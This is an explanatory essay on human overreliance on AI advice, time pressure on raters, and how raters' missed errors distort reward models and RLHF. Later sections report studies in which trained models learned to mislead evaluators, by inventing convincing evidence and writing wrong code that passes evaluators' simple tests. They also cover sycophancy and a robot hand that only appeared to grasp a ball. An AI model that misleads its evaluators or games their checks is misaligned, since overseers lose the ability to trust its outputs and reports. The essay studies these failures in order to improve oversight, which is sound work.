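In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people using a GPT-4 chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. The participants ranked items by their importance for survival, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who caught more of the errors tended to read the task carefully first, work more independently and edit what they pasted. Those who caught fewer often skipped the reading, pasted whole blocks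 of text and kept going back to the chatbot.

Some participants hesitated over an error, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted what it had told them. They had doubts and acted on them, so automatic belief and a lack of suspicion don't explain their mistake very well. Asking took little effort but was unlikely to expose the error, because the chatbot was the source of it. Counting these participants as non-checkers would suggest that they need more warnings, but they need a better source to check the answer against.

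The study can't show that these habits caused the errors, since careful people may both read instructions and know more. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits meant to make its help necessary, so some of the pasting was just participants following instructions.

### When people ignore good advice

For years, researchers worried about the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. People with this aversion are reluctant to rely on an algorithm even when it would do better than a person, especially after they see it make a mistake. Other studies have found algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice because it comes from a machine.

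Recent experiments with chatbots show little sign of a general aversion to AI. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, 405 people rated health claims presented as a news article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. False claims, such as that urine therapy works, seemed more credible as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than as an article, so the conversational style may matter more than the AI.

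Jones and colleagues compared AI with human advisers in a fourth experiment with feedback. The AI got people to agree with it 83% of the time, and the human advisers 65%. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly, so mistaking it for a person doesn't explain why they followed it.

Track records affected AI advisers more than human ones. An AI that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 90% of the people who disagreed with it in the fifth, compared with 55% for one that had been right in only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues conclude that AI benefits more from a good record. The results could also reflect algorithm aversion in its original sense, in which people judge an AI's mistakes more harshly than a person's. But the AI's rate had more room to drop, since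 it had persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, compared with 50% for the humans. Even after its mistakes, the AI was no less persuasive than the human advisers.

Older research on advice, which Marcoccia and colleagues summarise, found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when meeting in the middle would be more accurate. In much of that research people had their own estimate to defend, which may explain why the results seem to contradict the film experiments. Few people answering the film questions can have had a firm opinion about details such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade. Someone who accepts bad advice on an unfamiliar subject may therefore still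 resist good advice on a familiar one.

Follow rates can miss underuse because they leave out cases where people never consulted the AI. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, when the chatbot had the right answer, people with access to it still got 29% of the puzzles wrong. They saw the right answer and rejected it on only about 4% of the puzzles, and answered wrongly without consulting the chatbot on about 25%.

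People can also fail to benefit from good advice they asked for. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and others in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual sources.

The simple checking rule ignores the risk of rejecting a right answer. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the $1 check described earlier, which finds half of all $50 errors, saves $1.25 on average. But if the check also leads the person to reject 2% of the right outputs, at a cost of $20 each, those rejections cost $0.38 on average (0.95 × 0.02 × $20). That reduces the saving to $0.87, which is less than the $1 cost of the check.

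## How time pressure and mental load change acceptance

Time is more valuable to people who are short of it, so people in a hurry would be expected to check AI outputs less, and accept more wrong ones, even if their beliefs haven't changed. The Spinozan account, which holds that belief is automatic, also predicts that they will accept more wrong outputs, so an increase in acceptance under time pressure isn't enough to show that the account is right.

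### What pressure can change

Suppose that a reviewer with plenty of time flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. Pressure could change these rates in several ways:

| Effect of pressure | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Sensitivity falls | 50% | 16% | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Criterion rises | 45% | 5% | 1.53 | 0.90 |
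| Only the rejection of wrong outputs suffers | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |

The Spinozan account predicts the pattern in the last row, which is roughly what Gilbert found with the Hopi words. But informed guessing could produce the same figures, as it could in Gilbert's results.

Pressure can also change the results without changing how people judge an output. People may consult the AI more or less often, or run out of time. If researchers score unanswered questions as errors, they will count errors that didn't come from accepting an AI output.

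When people judge news headlines without AI, time pressure seems to reduce only their sensitivity, meaning how well they tell true headlines from false ones. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, a time limit lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% and estimated sensitivity from 1.44 to 1.17, but participants became no more inclined to call headlines true. If people believe claims by default and need time to reject them, the time limit should have made participants more inclined to call headlines true. However, being asked to judge the headlines may already have made them wary.

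### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second study, with the same puzzles and the same chatbot that was wrong half the time. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Everyone could consult the chatbot on six of the seven puzzles and had to solve the other one alone. "Frequent users" here means the 315 people who consulted it at least twice:

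| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers, if consulted | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers, if consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Frequent users correct when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users correct when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit clearly made the puzzles harder, since unaided accuracy fell by 14 points. Yet people followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as before, and its right answers less often. The Spinozan account instead predicts that people would accept more wrong answers and just as many right ones. If a wrong chatbot answer is the signal to detect, d′ fell from 0.19 to −0.14 and c from 0.76 to 0.52. People could barely tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones without the limit, and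 not at all with it. This change is uncertain, because the limit's effects on following right and wrong answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.102).

Frequent users nevertheless got fewer puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong. The two results are compatible because a person can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. Someone who distrusts "10 cents" still has to work out "5 cents" and type it before the time runs out.

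A further analysis of all three of Shaw and Nave's studies shows how much this matters. They took the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, and sorted them by what happened next. The first column here is approximate, and follows from the changes they published:

| Of 100 wrong answers that people consulted | No limit, no pay | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot | 76 | 80 |
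| Rejected its answer and got the puzzle right | 18 | 6 |
| Rejected its answer and still got the puzzle wrong | 6 | 14 |

With the time limit, people made about 12 fewer successful corrections per 100. In about eight of those 12 cases, they tried to do better than the chatbot and failed, and they followed it in only about four.

Ars Technica's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) correctly reported that the timer reduced people's tendency to correct the faulty AI by 12 percentage points, but a reader could easily take this to mean that 12 more people in every 100 gave in to the chatbot. Shaw and Nave's own summary, that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), can be misread the same way. Those odds appear to compare surrenders only with successful corrections. They went from about 76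 to 18 without the timer to 80 to 6 with it, and nearly all of the change comes from the drop in corrections.

Another complication is that Shaw and Nave scored unanswered puzzles as wrong but don't report how many there were. These puzzles may also explain why people under the time limit followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time in one analysis and 80% in the other. Suppose ten of every 100 people who consulted the chatbot ran out of time, and 72 followed it. That is 72% of everyone who consulted it, but 80% of the 90 who answered. If this explains the gap, the limit did make people more likely to follow a wrong answer, but only by about five points, and leaving timeouts in the total obscured the increase.

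A larger increase could have been rational, because people had more to gain from the chatbot when they were short of time. It was right half the time, which was much better than the 32.6% people managed alone with a time limit, but hardly better than they managed without one. If right and wrong chatbot answers count equally, frequent users solved about 42% of the timed puzzles, compared with 34% for people who used the chatbot once or never. Without the limit, the two groups did about equally well (50% and 51.5%). People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

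### Pathologists with ten seconds

The participants in Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues' *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) had far more relevant knowledge. Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with estimates from an AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on others. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown on half the images.

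Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%, an expert whose estimate without AI had been correct changed to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's incorrect estimate. Nineteen of these changes happened with the countdown and 19 without it.

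Although the two rates match, there were so few cases that the true rate under pressure could be about four percentage points higher or lower than the rate without it. The 7% is also a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right, so the rate at which experts followed wrong advice would be much higher. But the 7% may overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the estimates without AI. An expert who first said 24% might have said 27% two weeks later anyway.

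*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same experiment more finely, by measuring how far each expert moved from their own estimate towards the AI's. A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI's estimate, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). At those averages, if an expert's own estimate was 20% and the AI's estimate was 40%, the expert would settle on about 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but by an amount that would rarely change a diagnosis.

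They also conclude that pressure makes automation bias more severe when it occurs. In the 19 cases with the countdown, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the 19 cases without it. The individual errors varied so much that chance could easily produce this gap. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate. With the countdown, their average error fell from 15.3 points alone to 12.2 with the AI's estimates.

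### When the timer does increase overreliance

The strongest evidence that pressure makes people accept wrong advice comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers counted accepting a less effective or wrong recommendation as overreliance.

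In the main experiment, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Half of them saw a timer that gave them a recommended 60 seconds per alien. It turned red at zero but didn't cut anyone off, so unanswered questions could not distort the results as they may have in Shaw and Nave's study. A best medicine scored one point and a less effective one half a point:

| | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer |
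|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice shown first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| No AI | – | – | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

When the advice came first, the timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). The average score hardly changed, though, because most of the advice was good and following it kept people from making their own mistakes. The timer reduced accuracy five times as much for people working without AI.

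At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without the timer and 29 with it. With the timer, they would follow about seven poor recommendations instead of fewer than three, but their total score would rise from about 12 to 22. Accepting more errors to treat more patients is sensible when the complaints are minor, but terrible if a wrong medicine can kill.

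Half of the poor recommendations were also for medicines that worked, but less well than the best one. In those cases, finding a better medicine took extra effort and earned only half a point more. Some of the extra overreliance may therefore come from people deciding to accept a good enough answer. The checking rule predicts this, so the Spinozan account isn't needed to explain it.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues found a much smaller effect of time pressure. In it, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in every other block. When the advice came first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the two conditions more alike, so the researchers gave each person only one condition in the second experiment.

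Other studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rice and others in which people relied on it more under time pressure, and one by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which reliance could rise or fall, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. One reason for the disagreement may be that advice takes time to get and read. In Shaw and Nave's study, people had to open a chatbot to get advice, and they did so slightly less often under a time limit, whereas the alien doctors who relied on advice most could see the recommendation from the start. Raters are more like the doctors, because the output they judge is already on the screen.

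### Tasks that take minutes or hours

A countdown of a few seconds mainly limits how long people can think. On a longer task, time pressure can also keep them from reading sources, testing code or looking things up.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded each person's steps and estimated how many the same work would have taken without AI. A developer who took 10 steps instead of an estimated 16 saved 6 of the 16, which gives an offloading score of 0.375. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). Developers with less time also reused more of the AI's output directly and went back and forth with it less.

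The score does not depend on whether the AI's work was right, so a high score does not by itself show overreliance. Padmakumar and colleagues were also testing the score, and took it as established that time pressure increases reliance. Their result supports the score if that assumption holds, but it is weaker as separate evidence for the assumption. Still, developers who offloaded more tended to understand their own code less well afterwards, which would make it harder for them to spot a mistake later, even with time to look.

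*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found that more time may not make people lean on AI less, even if a shortage of time makes them lean on it more. In the study, 393 people were given a set of documents that differed in relevance and trustworthiness, and were asked to write an essay defending a decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a language model from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some never.

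People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone when both had 10 minutes, but worse essays when both had 30. The extra time substantially improved the work of people who began alone. It did little for those who began with the model, and they also remembered less of the documents. Participants rated their own critical thinking almost the same across conditions, so they probably didn't notice the difference.

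The essays don't show how many of the model's false claims people accepted, and writing is a different task from rating. But a rater also starts with a finished answer. If people who start from an AI's answer make poor use of extra time, a longer deadline may not lead raters to check much more carefully.

### A second task

Mental load can also come from doing a second task at the same time, such as searching for a digit in the experiments of Gilbert and of Pantazi and colleagues. Those experiments used labelled statements, while the classic experiments on load and automation used aircraft controls.

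In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people operate a flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. When people only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very well with either version.

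This happened only when a heavy load was combined with a steady system. People with the changeable system had just as much to do and stayed alert, and the steady system did no harm when people had nothing else to attend to. People who had too much to watch seem to have shifted their attention away from whatever looked least likely to need it. That resembles a decision not to check more than a failure to disbelieve, because when the system missed a malfunction, there was no claim to believe.

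Researchers call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the system doesn't flag it, and a commission error when a person adopts a wrong recommendation. A rater who approves a false answer is closer to making a commission error. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers mostly associate automation bias with multitasking, but have also found it in people doing a single task, perhaps because the automated output was hard to verify.

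Raters usually have only one task, but it can be demanding by itself. To compare two long answers, a rater has to remember the first while reading the second and keep the scoring rules in mind. This kind of load is hard to study separately from other causes of error. A long, technical answer strains memory more than a short, simple one, but it also takes more knowledge to judge. If raters miss more errors in it, either could be the reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a separate task, such as counting tones, which increases the load without changing the answer, but few rating jobs involve anything like it.

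### Long sessions

Fatigue is hard to isolate because people also learn during a session. Anthropic's testers, for example, may have been learning when they refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. The simulator experiments suggest that expectation can matter more than tiredness, at least over half an hour, because people with the changeable system kept catching its failures even though they had worked just as long as the others.

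A break would help show whether reviewers are less careful because they are tired or because experience has led them to expect good outputs. Rest should improve tired reviewers' work, but those who expect almost every output to be fine will return with the same expectation. Finding one serious error should do more to make them careful. Shorter shifts would therefore help tired reviewers but do little for the others.

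Some people also accept more bad advice than others from the start. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, people who overrelied more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten too. If a rater approves nearly everything late in a shift, a project manager would therefore need to compare those approvals with the rater's early work before blaming fatigue.

### The clock on a rating job

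The experiments that measured how often people accept wrong advice gave them between 10 and 60 seconds per decision. Experiments that allowed more realistic amounts of time measured essays and offloaded work instead. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that, outside experiments, pathologists' deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A rater paid by the task is in a similar position. They have no countdown either, but every minute they spend on one answer delays their pay for the next.

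The alien experiment comes closest to this arrangement, because people had a fixed session, a queue of cases and a recommended time they were free to exceed. But everything they needed to find the best medicine was on the screen. A rater often has to look for evidence elsewhere, and the puzzle and alien experiments don't capture how time affects that search.

Suppose a rater has ten minutes to compare two 500-word answers. Reading both at 250 words a minute takes four minutes. If each answer makes ten factual claims and each claim takes a minute to look up, the rater has time to check six of the 20. If one claim is false and the rater picks claims at random, the chance of finding it is 30%. With 20 minutes, the rater could check 16 claims, and the chance would be 80%. Even a completely sceptical rater who never tired would miss the error 70% of the time in ten minutes.

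Raters who know the subject will look up the claims that seem doubtful first and may find the error in a minute. A time limit hurts other raters most, because they have little basis for choosing which claims to check. Relaxing the deadline would not necessarily make raters resume the checks they had been skipping. Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study kept working quickly after the timer was gone, and raters who have learned to finish in ten minutes may do the same.

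## How errors that raters miss shape the trained model

A rater who runs out of time still has to submit a verdict, and the developer receives it in the same form as one that took an hour of research. A single bad label hardly matters, because a reward model learns from thousands of labels. If raters who miss errors choose at random, their mistakes mostly cancel out, but if they tend to favor the same kind of answer, the reward model learns to favor it too.

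### From labels to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + e^−x). Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. If a share s of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(s/(1 − s)). A share of 95% gives a gap of 2.94. If fewer than half choose A, the gap is negative and B scores higher.

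Suppose that raters compare a correct but plain answer with a wrong but polished one, and that each rater notices the error with probability q. Raters who notice it choose the correct answer 95% of the time. The rest can't tell which answer is right, so they go by how the answers read, and choose the correct one only 30% of the time. The correct answer's share is then

0.95q + 0.30(1 − q)

This is 50% when q is about 0.31. If fewer than about 31% of raters notice the error, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer above the right one.

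The table compares this with what happens if the raters who miss the error choose at random:

| Raters who notice the error | Share for the correct answer if the rest choose at random | Score gap | Share if the rest lean towards polish | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 60% | 77% | 1.21 | 69% | 0.80 |
| 31% | 64% | 0.57 | 50% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 59% | 0.36 | 43% | −0.28 |
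| 0% | 50% | 0 | 30% | −0.85 |

Raters who choose at random shrink the correct answer's lead but never reverse it. Even if four raters in five are guessing, the correct answer still gets the most votes, and a developer who collects enough labels will see that. If the same four raters tend to prefer a more polished wrong answer, the correct answer gets only 43% of the votes.

When each rater picks the correct answer 43% of the time, adding raters measures that rate more precisely but doesn't raise it. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the correct answer might still win by luck. With 10,000, it is about one point, and the wrong answer is almost sure to win. Taking a majority vote makes the labels less accurate, because a majority of 101 raters picks the correct answer only about 8% of the time.

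A contractor who clicks at random, like the one in Cox's report, may therefore do less harm than a conscientious one who is swayed by good prose. The arithmetic is the same whether raters missed the error because they believed the wrong answer, never thought to doubt it, or decided a check wasn't worth the time.

### From scores to behaviour

A reward model has to score outputs that no rater has seen, so it relies on features that the preferred outputs had in common. In the simplest case, each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. With q at 20%, the gap of −0.28 means that correctness adds 0.28 less than polish. Raters might also compare two plain answers, one of them wrong. Those who miss the error have no difference in polish to go by, so they guess, and correctness adds only 0.36. Polish must then add about 0.65, nearly twice as much as correctness.

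An answer that is both correct and polished still scores highest, so training on these labels does little harm on questions the model can easily get right. It does more harm on hard questions, where a polished answer is much easier to produce than a correct one.

Training can also amplify a small bias in the raters' labels. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the starting model gives the plain correct answer and the polished wrong one half the time each, and β is 0.1, the score gap of 0.28 makes the wrong answer about 17 times as likely as the correct one. The trained model then gives the correct answer only about 6% of the time, even though 43% of raters preferred it.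 Real training may stop well short of this ideal, and real reward models don't simply add up two features.

### Confident wording hides errors

The example assumes that style can decide the matter when raters miss an error. Style can also make them miss it in the first place, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models answer how-to questions, summarise news articles and write product descriptions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative on some prompts and cautious on others. Crowdworkers then marked whether each output contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true rate. The last column here divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers':

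| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by researchers | Most errors the crowdworkers can have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors even without any special instruction, and nearly all of them in the authoritative outputs. Two of the three detection rates are below 31%, the threshold below which the wrong answer wins in the example, although that threshold depends on made-up percentages.

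The researchers' own rates come from only about 60 outputs per instruction, so the 24.6% represents about 14 outputs and the 12.5% about six. The difference could be due to chance, and it may also reflect that the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The safer conclusion is that crowdworkers flagged authoritative outputs less than a third as often as cautious ones, even though those outputs were probably no more accurate.

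The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers earned 60 pence per pair of outputs and a median of over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

Raters may also give factual errors little weight in an overall score. In another experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 outputs and a different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Because the scorers were not the people who marked the errors, they may have missed some that the others caught. Either way, a developer who sees only the scores gets ratings that penalize factual errors much less than refusals.

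More assertive outputs also got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may just tend to sound assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of quality. The models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not be the cause. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can score well while sounding less assertive.

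### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A better test compares the same model before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers to their own prompts.

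The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They didn't know which outputs came from the trained model:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs approved, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
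| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers, although the answers had hardly become more accurate. In the first column, the evaluators judged answers correctly less often than a coin toss would have. That comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection even when the answer was right.

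Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Readers earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Hurried training labels don't explain the first column either, because the labelers had no time limit.

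The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently. The untrained one sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which revealed its errors.

Wen and colleagues trained the programming model without human labels. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The trained model produced wrong programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators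 had to rely on tests even more.

This part of the study is therefore better evidence about limited automatic checks than about raters. The two are related, because an evaluator who runs two easy tests is also doing a limited check.

When the researchers rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less. The problem was therefore mainly the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

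A possible weakness of the question-answering result is that the paper lists the question and its two options as the model's training input, but not the passage. Without the passage, the model would have had little chance to become more accurate, and persuasiveness would have been the easiest thing to improve. But it may have seen parts of the passages, since some of its quotations were genuine, and training on true correctness did make it more accurate.

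These models are old and weak, and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, which can answer many such questions correctly. Experiments from 2026 by Jones and colleagues showed that an AI can talk people out of correct answers when researchers instruct it to. The older study also showed that training can make wrong answers more persuasive without any such instruction.

### Agreement as a product of ratings

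Ratings can also reward sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a user's mistaken opinion. This can happen even if raters don't want flattery, because they may miss errors that match their own opinions. Readers in Abendroth and Richter's experiment accepted 60% of the false claims that fitted their opinions, but only 29% of those that contradicted them.

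If raters are evenly divided over whether a diet works, then on those figures a false claim in favour of the diet would convince about 45% of them, and so would a false claim against it. The raters' biases cancel out, and the reward model learns little about the diet. But if the raters have mentioned their opinions in their prompts, a model can side with each of them, and its false claims would then convince 60%. Errors that look random from one topic to the next would consistently favour answers that agree with the rater, and the reward model can learn that pattern.

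Raters are most likely to favour answers that agree with the user when they rate answers to their own questions, as they do on Chatbot Arena. A contractor who rates a stranger's conversation has less reason to favour the stranger's opinion, though they may still consider agreement polite. Hosking and colleagues cite 2023 research by Sharma and others, which found that training a model on human preferences can make it less truthful and more sycophantic.

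### Working out what the rater believed

A mistaken label could still be useful if the developer knew what the rater had believed about the output. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea, starting from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. Ordinary training rewards the hand for being in front of the ball. If the developer knows that the evaluator believed the hand was grasping the ball, training can reward grasping instead.

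In the mathematical version, every output has certain features, and the rater places a value on each one. An output's true worth is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its value. The rater's score uses the same values but counts only the features the rater thinks are there.

Suppose a rater gives working code 3 points and deducts 5 for a security hole. Two programs both work and have the same hole, but the rater notices it in only one, so one program gets 3 points and the other gets −2. Because the programs have the same features, ordinary training fits their average score of 0.5 and estimates the penalty for a hole at 2.5 points, half the true penalty. A method that accounts for what the rater noticed would treat the 3-point score as a score for code without a hole and recover the full penalty of 5.

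This works only if raters notice security holes at least sometimes. If they never do, their scores contain no information about how bad a hole is. Lang and Forré show that the scores would then be compatible even with a reward for security holes.

In practice, it is hard to find out what raters believed. The paper proposes using a capable AI model as a stand-in, for instance by prompting it to think about an output as a typical human evaluator would. It calls this the "most speculative part" of the proposal. A model can write what a person would write while still internally representing the error that the person would miss. The paper is theoretical and tests none of this.

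The method also works better when default acceptance rests on a definite belief that a developer can recover, such as the rater's belief that the hand was holding the ball. A rater who marks an answer "correct" because most answers are correct has no belief about that particular answer, except that it is probably fine.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, examine a different belief, which is how capable the rater thinks the trained system will be. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving should prefer the short road, but if the trained car drives clumsily, that preference could send it off the cliff.

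In the simplest example, the safe choice earns nothing, while the risky one leads to a second choice, where the system gains 10 if it chooses well and loses 10 if it chooses badly. If the system will choose well 90% of the time, the risky choice is worth 8 on average, but at 40% it is worth −2. A rater can understand everything in front of them and still give the wrong label, because the right label depends on what the system will do later.

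To see whether such beliefs affect real choices, the researchers showed people a video of a simulated car driving either safely or badly, then asked them to compare pairs of other clips, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. People who had seen the bad driver favoured caution more than those who had seen the safe one (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no such video. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

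In computer simulations, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and simulated raters assumed either the right or the wrong amount of clumsiness. When the agent had perfect control but the raters expected a random move half the time, its average return fell from 7.92 to 3.47. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four levels of clumsiness tested.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour as training goes on. Either would correct raters' expectations, but wouldn't help them find an error they had missed. Raters who have just watched the system perform well could even become less careful.

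### Right answers marked wrong

Raters can also reject correct answers. This becomes more likely as models improve, because a model's answer may draw on knowledge that the rater doesn't have.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers compared the agents' answers with solutions from the experts who had contributed the problems. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra had been right in every one of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

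The researchers had also accepted by default, in this case the answer key rather than the AI's output. Any rater who works from a reference answer may do the same.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the problem on a much larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors, mostly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, on six sets of physics problems. Only 19 were real model errors. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was wrong, and in 95 the grading method had rejected a correct answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as the equivalent (√6/18)P.

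This doesn't mean that 94% of all rejections by graders are mistaken. For four of the six sets, the physicists reviewed only questions on which all the model's attempts had been marked wrong, and faulty questions and answer keys tend to be concentrated there. They didn't check those sets for wrong answers that had been marked correct, so the review could raise the model's score more easily than lower it.

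As a model improves, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of its disagreements with the key. Suppose that 5% of reference answers are wrong and that the model's errors are independent of the key's. If the model gets 40% of questions wrong, it will be right in about 7% of its disagreements with the key. If it gets 2% wrong, it will be right in about 71% of them. A grader who has learned from weaker models to treat every mismatch as the model's mistake will therefore misjudge most of the stronger model's mismatches.

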